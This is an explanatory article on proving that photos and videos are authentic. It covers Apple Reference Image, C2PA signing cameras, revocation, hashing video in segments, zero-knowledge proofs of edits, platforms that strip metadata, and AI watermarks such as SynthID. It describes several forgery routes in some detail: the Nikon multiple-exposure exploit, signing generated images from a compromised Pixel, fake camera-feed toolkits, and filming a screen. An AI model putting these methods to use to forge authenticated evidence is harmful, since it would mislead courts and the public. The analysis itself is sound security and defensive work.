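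Anonymity makes it harder for a witness who wants to come forward to prove that her phone took the picture. The reference image proves only that some iPhone did. The serial number in the negative could help her if she keeps a copy. Once she has developed the picture, the phone moves the negative to its deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless she recovers it.

### Where the feature works, and what California will require

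At launch, the feature was not available in China because of regulatory requirements, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). In the European Union, the new iPhones could not capture reference images at first, although people there could develop and view them. Since users can pass on undeveloped negatives, an editor in Paris could in principle have developed one sent by a photographer in Minneapolis.

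Viewing a reference image requires recent Apple software. In a press release, Apple (2026) offers developers a way to display reference images in their own apps on iOS, iPadOS and macOS 27. A police lawyer with a Windows computer can check a C2PA photograph on a public website, but would need an Apple device to examine a witness's reference image.

The witness must also have prepared. Reference mode is off until the user enables it, and Sony's customers have to buy a licence. People who film an arrest rarely know a minute earlier that they will, so a signature that requires changing the camera mode will usually be missing from footage of such events.

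In 2025 California amended its AI Transparency Act through Assembly Bill 853, which covers capture devices that a manufacturer first produces for sale in the state from 1 January 2028. These include still and video cameras, phones and voice recorders. The manufacturer must let users include a hidden disclosure in what they record, giving the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. The device must add this disclosure by default. These requirements apply only as far as they are technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, which suggests C2PA.

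Apple Reference Image would not be enough to comply with the law, because it is off by default and works with only one lens in one mode. How much the law helps a witness will depend on how manufacturers interpret "disclosure". Most phones already write the model, date and time into each photograph. These would be evidence in a signed manifest, but phones store them as ordinary metadata, which anyone can change with free software.

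The law covers video, unlike most current products for photographers. A new phone bought in California in 2028 should automatically mark a 60-second recording of an arrest. However, models first produced for sale before 2028 are exempt, so many bystanders will still be recording unmarked video in 2030.

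## When the camera is compromised or films a screen

A forger can get a genuine signature on a false picture without breaking the camera's cryptography. Light reaches the sensor, the sensor sends data to the processor, software turns the data into a picture, and a chip signs it. If a false picture enters anywhere before the last step, the camera signs it like any other.

### A Nikon that signed another camera's picture

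About a week after Nikon's Z6III gained C2PA signing in August 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack got his camera to sign a picture taken on his other Z6III, which did not have signing switched on. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* traces the problem to the multiple-exposure mode, which combines photographs inside the camera. The mode accepted the other camera's image as a layer, and the signing software treated the combination as the camera's own work. A public checking tool then accepted the file. Horshack, who called features like this "soft targets", had not touched the key or the signature.

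Later that month he had the same camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. His first experiment had used a photograph of a computer screen, but this time the camera signed an exact digital copy of the generated image, repackaged as Nikon raw data, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. The pug came out in two tones because Horshack hadn't had time to write a proper colour conversion.

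The pug picture undermines the idea that a raw file proves where a picture came from. One commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, argues that AI models can't produce convincing raw sensor data and that nobody will spend much time training one to do it. Horshack needed only software to convert an ordinary picture into raw data. The checking tool tested only the signature, but a careful examiner could also have looked for the noise and faulty pixels of a particular sensor, which a converted picture lacks unless its maker adds them.

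### Revoked certificates that still passed

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* reported the suspension of the service a day later. Within about two weeks, Nikon emailed registered users to say it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch.

Honest photographers also lost their proof. Nikon told them that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". A signed photo of an arrest on 1 September, for example, would have become no better as evidence than an unsigned one. Nikon could not have spared these photographers by revoking only the later certificates, because the flaw had been there since the first day.

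Most viewers would not have noticed the revocation. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* explains that C2PA's software kit can look up whether a certificate has been revoked, but the available checking tools skipped that step by default and so continued to accept Horshack's pictures. When he forced the tools to check, the pictures failed, as they should. He asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic, since Nikon had no control over other people's software.

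heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that a camera holding a certificate could go on signing until it next connected to Nikon's online service. A forger could therefore keep a camera signing by leaving it offline.

Apple's later design avoids both faults. The viewer's device checks revocation lists itself, and a data centre issues the final signature, so a phone with a revoked sensor can't keep producing valid reference images by staying offline.

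### A Pixel that signs with its key still in the chip

The security researcher David Buchanan targeted Pixel phones because Google's camera app had C2PA's top security rating. Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026) presents an AI-generated picture that a public checking site accepted as an unedited photograph from the Pixel's camera app. Buchanan also uploaded a generated video, and YouTube labelled it "captured with a camera".

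The secret key never left the phone's security chip. The chip stops people from copying the key, but it signs a hash, which doesn't show whether the picture came from the sensor. The chip depends on the operating system to let only the camera app request that signature, so somebody who controls the operating system can make requests that appear to come from the camera app.

Google tries to rule out compromised phones before it issues a certificate. The phone's hardware sends a signed report on the phone's condition, called a *key attestation*. It covers whether the phone is locked to approved software, whether that software is the manufacturer's own, and which security update is installed. If an owner has replaced the system in the usual way, the attestation shows it and Google refuses the certificate. But somebody can exploit a flaw to take control of a phone that started up normally. Everything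 in the attestation is still correct in that case, so Google's servers issue certificates as usual.

Buchanan doubts that the standard remedy, fixing each flaw and requiring the latest update, can keep up. On the day of the post, published attacks worked on fully updated Pixels. Governments and phone-forensics companies can stockpile flaws that nobody else knows about, and cheap physical attacks on the hardware work regardless of updates. Buchanan concludes that C2PA on Android is "broken, in a way that cannot be realistically patched".

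The last point may be slightly too strong. One of Buchanan's physical attacks stopped working on a Samsung phone after a security update switched on an extra protection, although it still worked on Pixels. The stockpiles are a harder problem, and they matter to the witness because phone-forensics companies sell to police forces. In a dispute over an arrest, the police may be better able to sign a false picture than anyone else involved.

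Google did little visibly in response. The label disappeared from the YouTube video on the day of the post. Buchanan, who presumed that Google had removed it by hand, linked to another forged video instead.

Content Credentials were also reaching more people. Eight days later, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) reported that Google's messaging app could now show how a picture, video or sound file had been made. Sood points out that the feature doesn't tell users whether something is real or fake. Someone who reads that a photograph came from a camera may well conclude that it is real anyway.

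### False data on the way to the signer

A forger can also swap the picture before the camera app receives it. *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems* (Okunytė, 2026) describes a toolkit that makes prepared photos and videos look like a live camera feed. It is used against "know your customer" (KYC) identity checks, in which a company asks a customer for a live picture of their face. A camera app that signs pictures has much the same weakness, because it signs whatever arrives as camera data.

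In the version Apple warns of, the forger leaves the phone's software alone and feeds false pixel data into the connection between sensor and processor. The phone has started normally, has the latest update and is running the genuine camera app, so its attestation is accurate but doesn't reveal the false data. Young and colleagues raise the same issue for protected hardware in general, since a secure place to sign is of limited use unless the path into it is also secure.

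Signing inside the sensor prevents this attack and removes most of the advantage Buchanan gained by controlling the operating system. On an iPhone in Reference mode, an intruder with the same control could delete a digital negative or delay its second timestamp, but changing even one pixel would invalidate the signature.

A well-equipped laboratory could still try to extract the key from the sensor's silicon, or a dishonest insider could get Apple to certify a key that belongs to no sensor. Each sensor has its own key, so months of work extracting one would give the forger a single signing key, which Apple could revoke once it noticed. The forger would also have to imitate the physical characteristics of that sensor's raw data well enough to pass Apple's scoring network.

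Three weeks before Apple published its design, Buchanan predicted that controlling both hardware and software would give the company a significant advantage. Buchanan expected the easiest attacks to become optical ones, such as photographing screens.

### Filming a screen

In recapture, someone films or photographs a screen with a camera that has not been tampered with. The sensor, software and signature all work as designed, and the file shows what was in front of the lens. Developers raised this problem soon after Apple published its design, according to InfoQ. Apple promises "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor", and a photograph of a monitor fits that description.

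Google uses the term "air-gapping" for photographing a screen that shows synthetic content. It acknowledges that this is possible on the help page for YouTube's camera label, quoted in the Hacker News discussion of Buchanan's post. It expects camera makers to keep developing ways to detect this, of varying sophistication.

Sony's answer is the depth evidence that its cameras record with each still. One way to measure depth through a single lens, which may differ from Sony's, is to compare the view through the left half of the lens with the view through the right half. Many cameras already do this to focus. Between the two views, a point at distance *Z*₁ shifts relative to a point at distance *Z*₂ by about

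δ = *bf*(1/*Z*₁ − 1/*Z*₂),

where *b* is the distance between the centres of the two halves and *f* is the focal length.

Suppose a professional camera has a 35 mm lens and *b* is 8 mm. If an officer is 5 metres from the camera and the wall behind him is 10 metres from it, δ is 0.028 mm, or between five and six pixels on a typical sensor. If the camera instead films this scene on a monitor facing it, the officer and the wall are at the same distance, so δ is zero. Tilting the monitor doesn't hide this, because the shift changes at a constant rate across any flat surface, and software can recognise that pattern.

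The method gets a much weaker signal when everything is far away. If the officer is 50 metres from the camera and the wall 100 metres, δ falls to about half a pixel, and a real street looks almost as flat as a screen. Phone lenses are worse because they are small. With *f* of 7 mm and *b* of 2 mm, the nearer scene gives a shift of about one pixel. Using two lenses 15 mm apart would multiply that by 7.5. A commenter on Hacker News suggested that Apple could also sign a depth map from the iPhone's laser scanner. A depth check also has to allow for genuine pictures of flat things, such as a mural or a document.

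Sony advertises its check without giving a detection rate or an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how reliable a pass is. Any published rate would need careful interpretation, because a forger can make many attempts and publish only one that passes. Suppose a check wrongly passes one recaptured picture in 20. Sony's basic plan allows 30 reports a month, so a forger who used them all would have a 79% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95³⁰), if the attempts were independent. Sony might notice an account that kept failing.

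Apple handles repeated attempts better, because it keeps a running score for each sensor as well as scoring each picture. But its paper doesn't specify whether the scoring checks for recaptured screens. Gregory notes this gap and adds that makers of specialist capture apps have included such checks in their fraud defences for some time.

A beacon could also expose footage filmed from a screen. Suppose the beacon's output determines which part of the scene the second lens magnifies five times, and both lenses record 4K video. A screen filling the main picture would need to be about 19,200 pixels across to look sharp through the second lens, but a 4K monitor has only 3,840. The shop sign would appear as coloured dots. This check doesn't help if the forger controls the phone, because he can then generate both views without filming a screen.

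None of this protects video at present, because Sony's service for photographers and Apple's both cover only stills. Photographic film doesn't solve the problem either, since anyone can expose a negative to a picture on a screen, as several people in the Hacker News discussion pointed out.

### Scenes staged for the camera

If two friends stage a scene with a hired uniform, the sensor still records real light from real people at different distances. The depth check passes, the sensor signs the footage, and Apple's time window shows the correct ten minutes. These methods all test how the light became a file, so they can't detect staging, which happens before the light reaches the lens.

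Time bounds do limit staging a little. Actors who restage the arrest on Wednesday can't get Tuesday's time window, so whoever stages it must either know about the arrest in advance or set up within minutes. They would probably also have to use a different street, because there were bystanders on the real one.

The signature wouldn't show that the street was different. Apple Reference Image doesn't collect location, which Gregory considers an advantage because location data can be inaccurate and can endanger the photographer. A genuine reference image from another city could therefore have the right time but a false caption. Sony's reports include the date and time of capture but don't verify the caption either.

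False captions are the easiest way to mislead, since the person posting one needs no equipment and may not know it is wrong. The Colorado video that people took for an immigration arrest was genuine throughout. A recording can also mislead by starting late. If the man had hit the officer two seconds before the witness started recording, her 60-second video could carry a valid signature and still not show the blow.

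### What an offline device can vouch for

Young and colleagues published their finding on offline devices in January 2026, seven months before Buchanan's post. They call a result high-confidence when a checker can establish that the claims about a file's origin and edits are accurate and unaltered since signing. They judge this infeasible when a conventional offline camera or recorder adds those claims.

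Their reasoning depends on who runs the machine. In a data centre, the administrators want the signing service to work properly. On most computers and other devices besides phones, the administrator is the owner, who may be the forger, and most operating systems let the owner replace or alter any program. Hardware storage can stop the owner from copying a key, but it does little to stop an unauthorised program from using the key without copying it.

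Buchanan did this on a phone, where the Microsoft team had expected better security. Young and colleagues call the problem "relatively tractable" on mobile devices because Android and iOS can detect whether a phone's owner has taken full control of it. They cite Google's announcement of the Pixel's security rating, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). After August 2026, Young and colleagues' judgement needs qualifying, because Android can recognise only some takeovers.

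Dedicated cameras may be even less secure. On Hacker News, one commenter asked whether Sony or Leica did better than Google, and another bet that they did considerably worse. People have managed to run their own programs on many digital cameras, whose makers didn't design them with security in mind.

Young and colleagues recommend protected hardware that handles the picture as well as the key, and checking tools that display low-security results in a way that discourages people from relying on them too much. C2PA's assurance levels could identify such results, but a level reflects what the certification authority knew when it issued the certificate, and the Pixel app had the highest level.

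The team also describes a forger who signs a generated image with a certificate stolen from someone's device. A checking tool can catch this only if the victim has reported the theft, the keepers of the trusted list have acted on the report, and the tool looks up revoked certificates, which the tools in the Nikon case didn't do by default.

The team still sees a use for offline signing, because people who film abuses often have no reliable internet connection, or good reason not to use one. It wants secure devices to be widely available to these people, and it asks the industry to make sure that genuine footage without any record doesn't lose its credibility.

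### What a forged signature costs

Many defenders of camera signatures accept that a determined forger can get round them. One commenter on Hacker News expected even a flawed system to stop 99.9% of malicious users, many of whom don't bother to remove a visible watermark. Others replied that this success would teach the public to trust the label, making people easier to deceive when money or power is at stake. Another commenter argued that casual forgers wouldn't need to attack a phone, since a website with one compromised phone could sign pictures for everybody.

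Both sides have a point, because a signature's value depends on who might have made the fake. Suppose one genuine arrest photograph in ten carries a signature, and only one fake in a thousand does. A signature then multiplies the odds that a photograph is genuine by 100 (0.1 divided by 0.001). If a signing website became popular and one fake in 20 carried a signature, the factor would fall to 2. If the only plausible forger were an agency that signed every fake it made, the factor would be 0.1, so a signature would make the photograph less likely to be genuine.

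The figures are invented, but they show why a signature helps the witness more than it helps the police. She is accused of faking an arrest with her phone, and few ordinary people can forge a Pixel signature. A signed clip from the department's body camera would deserve less trust, because the department controls the device and can pay experts to forge a signature.

Revocation limits the damage only after somebody discovers a forgery. Horshack and Buchanan announced their forgeries, but a government with a secret method would keep quiet. Even Nikon, which knew almost at once, took about two weeks to tell users that their certificates were void, and a false clip of an arrest would already have misled viewers by then. The delay matters less in court, where a judge may see the file a year later, provided the expert's tool checks for revocation.

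The companies differ in how precisely they can revoke trust in photographs. Nikon revoked all its certificates. Apple can revoke trust in one photograph or in all those from one sensor. Because each Pixel photograph has its own certificate, Google could revoke trust in every photograph from one phone only if it kept a private record like Apple's, which would weaken the photographer's anonymity.

Revoking a whole sensor also discredits its genuine pictures, which is why one of Schneier's readers feared for journalists' evidence. If officers seized a phone and used it to make fakes, its earlier photographs should still be trusted. An upper bound showing that they existed before the seizure could make that possible, as long as the company revoked only pictures from after the seizure.

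Independent recordings are the strongest defence. A forger who wants to fake signed pictures from an iPhone, a Pixel and a Sony has to defeat three designs and make the pictures consistent with one another. Suppose two bystanders film an arrest from 5 metres apart, with the officer 5 metres in front of them and a wall 5 metres behind him. Their phones will show him against parts of the wall that are 5 metres apart. If both phones had filmed the same screen, he would appear against the same brick in each recording. A forger would need a separate view of the arrest for each phone, with every shadow and gesture matching. The bystanders also have to be strangers to one another, because three phones controlled by one person are little better than one.

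### The arrest video from a compromised phone

Suppose a police expert shows that spyware had controlled the witness's phone since Monday without her knowledge. On Tuesday, a capture app signed her video, she posted it at 6:25 pm, and she sent its hash to a public record the same evening.

The capture signature is now worthless. The app received its footage from the phone's software and used a key that the intruder could also use, so the intruder could have had it sign a generated clip. The video may still be real, but she is in the same position as someone whose phone never signed anything.

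The upper bound still holds, because it depends on machines the intruder doesn't control. Spyware could have altered the video before she hashed it, or sent a hash of some other file to the record, but it couldn't make a hash arrive before it was sent. If the file she produces matches Tuesday's entry, that file existed on Tuesday.

Whether she has a lower bound on the recording time depends on how the beacon value was used. If the app merely wrote the value into the signed record, the intruder could have attached it to a clip from last month. Apple's time token would still give a lower bound if the intruder had taken over the operating system, but not if the intruder had stolen the sensor's key. A beacon value that determined which part of the street the second lens magnified would give one in both cases. A verifier could look up the archived value, work out what the close-up should show,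 and compare it with the footage without relying on the phone. To fake this, the intruder would have to generate the close-up in time.

The witness had no such app, but her video matches the other bystanders' videos, so it can't be a recording of an older arrest, whatever software was running on her phone. Even with control of her phone, a forger would have had only the 15 minutes before she posted the video to fake it.

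## Keeping the proof when footage is edited and shared

Suppose that before posting her video, the witness had wanted to blur a child's face, visible from second 30 to second 34, and cut the first 20 seconds, which show her front door. A capture app had signed the original, and she had sent its hash to a public record. Neither proof would apply to the edited file, because a hash matches only the exact bytes it was computed from. Posting the video unedited wouldn't help either, since social media sites usually recompress videos, which changes the bytes.

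### Keeping the original

The simplest solution is to edit a copy and keep the original. Apple's digital negative works this way. If the police dispute the blurred clip, the witness can give the original to a newspaper or a court's expert, who checks its signature and timestamp and then compares the two videos. This works whatever edits the witness makes and whatever a website does to the copy.

If she could publish the original, viewers could repeat her edits and compare the results, as Daniel Kang and colleagues observe in *ZK-IMG* (2022). But she blurred the child's face because she didn't want to publish it, so people who see only the edited clip have to trust whoever compared it with the original. The original also has to survive, and the police may seize her phone as evidence, so she should leave a copy with somebody else.

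### Signed edit records

Under the C2PA standard, an editing program adds a new manifest to the file it produces. The manifest lists the program's actions and names the earlier file as an *ingredient*. An ingredient can be a *parent* (the file that the program edited), a *component* (such as a clip inserted into a longer video) or an *input* (such as the prompt for an AI generator).

In the witness's case, a blurring app would open the signed original, check the phone's manifest, and write a second one that names the original as the parent and contains the hash of the blurred video. A newspaper's editing program would then cut the first 20 seconds and add a third. A reader's checking tool would find three valid signatures, which support the following statements:

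| Statement | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|
| The phone recorded a file with a certain hash | The phone and its capture app |
| The blurred video came from that file, and only the face changed | The blurring app |
| The shorter video came from the blurred one, and only the first 20 seconds are missing | The newspaper's program |
| The reader's file is the one that the newspaper's program signed | Nobody's, because the reader can compare the hashes |

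The reader can't check the first two hashes because she doesn't have the earlier files. C2PA accepts this and holds that people can trust a file based on its latest signer, even when part of the file's history is missing.

ZCAM is a kit from the company Succinct for building signing cameras. According to its documentation, when a photographer exports a ZCAM picture from the editing program Capture One, the file keeps the capture manifest and gains an edit manifest. ZCAM's own checks then fail because they cover the hash of the original, so only Capture One's signature connects the edited picture to the original.

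Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026) object in *HyperVerITAS* that every editing program now has to guard a secret key, which is hard to enforce for consumer software and harder still for open-source software. A forger who controls the computer could also get the blurring app to sign a different video without stealing the key, much as Buchanan did with the Pixel's camera app.

Accurate edit records can also mislead. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic footage look synthetic. For example, somebody who wants to discredit a genuine photo of the arrest could use an AI tool to change a patch of sky. The tool would correctly record that AI had modified the picture, but a website might shorten this to "AI". The Microsoft team wants checking sites to show where the picture was edited and, where possible, a thumbnail of the earlier version.

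### Hashing a video in segments

Hashing a video in pieces can make it easier to cut without losing the proof. For example, the witness's app could divide her 60-second video into 30 two-second segments, hash each one, combine the hashes in a tree like those used for timestamps, and sign only the root.

She then publishes seconds 20 to 60. A viewer's software hashes the 20 segments in the clip and needs two more hashes, 64 bytes in total, to compute the signed root. One covers the first 16 seconds of the original recording and the other covers the next four. The segments' positions in the tree also show that ten segments are missing from the beginning and none from the middle.

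Blurring the child's face changes two segments. If the witness supplies the original hashes of those two, the other 18 still match, and viewers can see exactly which four seconds she altered. Her cuts must fall between segments. Each segment must begin with a complete frame, because compressed video mostly stores the changes from one frame to the next.

Live broadcasts have to be signed in segments because there is no finished file to hash. The signer also has to tie each segment to its stream and position, or somebody could insert genuine segments from one broadcast into another. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) describes a prototype that uses temporary signing keys and adds 0.56% to the data sent. Earlier work, which put a full manifest in every segment, added about 5% on low-quality streams.

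### Proving an edit without showing the original

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here, the prover shows that they have a picture signed by a camera, and that applying certain edits to it gives the published picture. The published picture and the list of edits are public, but the original stays secret. Nobody has to trust the editing program, because a program that made any other change couldn't produce a valid proof.

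Cropping is the easiest edit to explain. Every pixel in the published picture must equal a particular pixel in the original, so a million-pixel picture has a million differences that must all be zero. A checker can test them all at once by multiplying each difference by its own random number and adding up the results. If every difference is zero, the total is zero. If any is not, the chance that the total is still zero is about 1 in 10³⁸ when the arithmetic uses 127-bit numbers.

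The software makes the prover commit to the original, then derives the random numbers from a hash of that commitment, so that the prover cannot choose the original after seeing the numbers. Further steps hide the pixels from the checker.

Such proofs used to be slow to produce. PhotoProof, a 2016 system by Assa Naveh and Eran Tromer, needed a few minutes for a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, the size of an icon. *ZK-IMG* handled high-definition pictures on ordinary hardware for as little as $0.48 each. VerITAS, a 2025 system by Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh, handled 30-megapixel pictures but used up to 120 GB of memory.

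Greiner and colleagues compared their own system with VerITAS and two others on a laptop with 36 GB of memory. One was TilesProof-MT, which splits a picture into tiles. The other came from Dziembowski, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh (2025), in *VIMz*, and works through a picture in small steps. Each system had to prove a crop that removed half the picture. The table gives the largest picture that each one managed:

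| System | Picture | Time to prove | Memory | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS | 33 megapixels | 6.7 minutes | 27 GB | 363 MB | 63 seconds |
| TilesProof-MT | 33 megapixels | 30 minutes | 3.1 GB | 129 KB | 4.9 minutes |
| VIMz | 33 megapixels | 1 hour 52 minutes | 9.4 GB | 11 KB | 0.5 seconds |
| VerITAS | 4 megapixels | 4.5 minutes | 27 GB | 940 KB | 19 seconds |

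VIMz looks the most practical for a newspaper, even though it takes two hours to make a proof, because the newspaper makes the proof once and every reader has to download and check it. A HyperVerITAS proof is more than three times the size of the uncompressed original. Another version of HyperVerITAS makes proofs of about 55 KB, but it ran out of memory above 8 megapixels.

Today's cameras are a bigger obstacle than speed. A proof has to show that the secret original matches the hash the camera signed, and Greiner and colleagues consider this prohibitively slow for SHA-256. They use a different hash, which multiplies the pixel values by a table of random numbers and adds up the results. They think manufacturers can reasonably be expected to support it, since Sony and Leica already build signing into their cameras. The method can't help with photographs taken before manufacturers add that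 support.

A proof can also leak information about the original picture. To turn a colour picture grey, software computes a weighted average of red, green and blue for each pixel and rounds it. VerITAS reveals the rounding errors, and Greiner and colleagues warn that someone may be able to reconstruct the original with high fidelity from these errors and the grey picture. Their system keeps the errors secret and proves only that they are small.

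*JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) describes a lighter method, a signature that survives cropping but no other edit, and contrasts its speed and size with those of zero-knowledge proofs.

The same kind of proof can hide details in the record that comes with a picture. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) replaces the location in a C2PA manifest with a proof that the camera was within some distance of a public reference point. The witness could show that she was near the place of the arrest without revealing which house she filmed from. These proofs take seconds to make and milliseconds to check.

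### Whether a cropped picture should pass

*Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026), by contrast, describes a system that deliberately rejects cropped video. The system hides a signature in the picture itself, designed to survive recompression and rescaling. The paper argues that a checker that tolerated a 20% crop "would certify a frame missing one fifth of its ...".

The objection is strongest for the kind of edit the witness made. The police could say that the man hit the officer during the 20 seconds she cut. Neither the tree of hashes nor a zero-knowledge proof can rule this out, because both are designed to work without the missing part. But rejecting every edited video would force her to choose between exposing a child and having no proof. It is probably better to accept the video and prominently show that it was edited, which the public list of edits makes possible. A reader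 would see that 20 seconds are missing, and a judge could ask for them.

### Proofs for video

*Eva*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, presented the first system of this kind for compressed video. The 2025 version took about 2.4 hours on consumer hardware to prove the editing of a two-minute 720p clip, and the proof was only 448 bytes long. At that rate, the witness's 60 seconds of footage would take a little over an hour.

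Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Two-Level IVC* that Eva used 42.6 GB of memory in their cropping tests and works only with H.264, a common compression format. Checking its proof also requires decoding the whole video, which takes 114 seconds for a one-minute clip. Their own system needs no graphics card and works on uncompressed frames. It took 112 seconds to prove a crop of one 720p frame using less than 0.5 GB of memory, or 31 seconds using 2.8 GB. The proof stays at about 30 KB however long the video is, and checking it takes 0.3 to 2.2 seconds.

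The witness's video has 1,800 frames, so proving all of it would take 56 hours or just under 16 hours in the two settings. With segments, only the four altered seconds need a proof, and those 120 frames would take 3.7 hours or about one hour. Bai and colleagues tested cropping and conversion to grey, but not blurring. Instead of blurring the face, the witness could cover it with a white box, which Greiner and colleagues treat as the same kind of operation as a crop.

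Two details of the system by Bai and colleagues need checking before anyone relies on it. In the published cropping procedure, the proof compares the value tied to the camera's signature only with the first block of the first frame. Unless the camera also signs a hash that covers the remaining blocks, a forger could presumably keep that block and replace everything after it. The proofs also depend on elliptic curves of about 255 bits, close to the size that Valsorda suspects is weak. If these curves are weak too, an attacker could prove edits that never took place. The HyperVerITAS version in the table avoids elliptic curves, but its proofs are enormous.

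Recompression remains a problem for all of these systems, because a proof applies to one exact output. If a website makes five versions of the witness's clip for different screens and connections, each needs its own proof, and the website is the obvious party to make them. People usually edit and resize videos before posting them, so *zk-Cinema* (Frolov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) expresses common edits as matrix multiplications, which take little computation to prove. The system can use fast storage and many processors at once, so it might suit a data centre better than a phone.

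### What happens after the upload

None of this helps viewers if the website discards the record, a problem older than C2PA. In 2016 the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a consortium of news agencies and media companies, tested 15 social media sites. *Many social media sites still remove image rights information from photos* reports that some of the most popular sites lost important metadata, and some scored worse than in a similar test in 2013.

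Recent tests have mostly looked at whether sites label AI-generated material. In autumn 2025 the online publication Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 new items and reported the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

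These percentages depend heavily on which generators the tester used. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item from OpenAI, which uses C2PA manifests. Meta AI instead marks its pictures in an ordinary metadata field. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of those pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. A test with more Meta AI pictures would have given LinkedIn a lower score.

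Indicator counted visible labels, which are weak evidence of whether a site keeps the manifest. A site can read a manifest, show a label and then delete the manifest, or keep the manifest and show nothing. Both tests also used only AI-generated material, so they don't show how the platforms would treat a signed video from the witness's phone.

*Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) reports on tests that put signed clips from several commercial video generators through routine processing. Re-encoding a clip removed the manifest, and so did moving the clip to a new file format without changing the pictures. The tests used at most three clips for each combination of company and process, but the result is unsurprising because a manifest is stored in the file around the video. The Joint Video Experts Team, which develops video compression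 standards, has designed signatures that are stored inside the compressed video itself. These should survive a change of file format, but not recompression.

Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta are two of the companies best placed to fix this, and both helped write the standard. IPTC's FAQ on Content Credentials lists them among the members of C2PA's steering committee. But participation is voluntary. The Washington Post, in an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, called the system "effectively useless" if social media platforms don't implement it.

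A platform that recompresses a video could, like any other editing program, check the manifest on arrival, name the uploaded file as the parent, and sign a new manifest for each version it makes. Viewers would have to trust the platform for that step, but they already rely on it to show them the right video. Young and colleagues ask platforms at least to let users download the complete manifest. Until platforms do, the witness should post the edited clip wherever people will see it and link to a copy, with its record intact, on a site that doesn't alter files.

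## What labels and watermarks say about AI-generated media

The generated clip of the arrest goes through the same uploads as the witness's video and can lose its record in the same way. Both records support an *origin claim*, a statement about which device or service produced a file. A capture signature supports the claim that a camera took a picture, while the marks on a generated clip support the claim that a particular AI service made it.

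### One clip through the marking process

Suppose the man who made the clip on Thursday used a commercial service. Its model generates the video from his description. A second program then changes the pixels slightly to add a *watermark*, a hidden signal that a detector can read later. Finally, the service writes and signs a C2PA manifest containing the hash of the watermarked file and a statement that an AI system created the video. The service has to add the watermark before computing the hash, because changing the pixels afterwards would mean the hash no longer matched.

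All of this happens in a data centre, and the clip's maker receives only the finished file. Buchanan, by contrast, got the Pixel to sign a false picture by taking control of the phone.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also introduced a public checker in May. Anyone can upload a picture, and the tool looks for OpenAI's manifest and for SynthID, a watermark that Google developed and OpenAI now also uses. The tool has accepted audio files since July. If it finds neither mark, the result is inconclusive, because marks can be lost.

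A journalist who has the file exactly as the service delivered it will find both the manifest and the watermark. If her copy came through a messaging app, the manifest is probably gone, and she has to rely on the watermark.

### How a watermark works

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe Google's system for pictures. It uses two neural networks. The encoder *f* takes a finished picture *x* and returns an almost identical one, *f*(*x*). The decoder *g* takes any picture and judges whether the mark is there. Google trains them together to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

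ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, +1 means "marked", and −1 means "unmarked". The symbol τ is an everyday edit, such as cropping or compression, chosen at random. Because the decoder receives pictures only after such edits, the encoder learns to hide a signal that survives them. The function *d* measures how different the two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference Google allows. A larger ε would allow a sturdier mark, but people might notice it.

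A watermark can also carry a message. A version of SynthID that Google offers to partners fits 136 bits into a 512 by 512 pixel picture, which is enough to identify the company or model that made the picture.

The decoder's output is a score, so the checker needs a threshold. Gowal and colleagues set it by comparing the score with those of pictures known to be unmarked. If *m* of *n* unmarked pictures score at least as high as the one under test, then

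*p* = (1 + *m*)/(*n* + 1).

An operator who will accept false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures sets the checker to report a mark only when *p* is 0.001 or less. If four of 9,999 unmarked comparison pictures score at least as high as the picture being checked, *p* is 0.0005 and the checker reports a mark. If 14 do, *p* is 0.0015 and it doesn't. The operator can make a similar comparison with marked pictures, and the checker can give no answer when the two comparisons are inconclusive. The false-alarm rate holds only if the comparison pictures resemble those that people upload.

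Google tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs, applying 30 kinds of everyday edit at random strengths. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the decoder found the mark in 99.98% of marked pictures, compared with 90.62% for the best of seven rival systems. In the hardest test, which combined several edits at their most severe settings, the decoder found the mark in 98.06%.

Suppose a website checks a million pictures, of which 10,000 carry the mark, and the checker has a 0.1% false-alarm rate. It finds nearly all of the marked pictures and wrongly flags 990 of the others, so about 9% of its flags are wrong. Software that looks for traces of generation without a planted mark does far worse. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a detector finds 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If one item in 100 is synthetic, about 52% of its flags are wrong.

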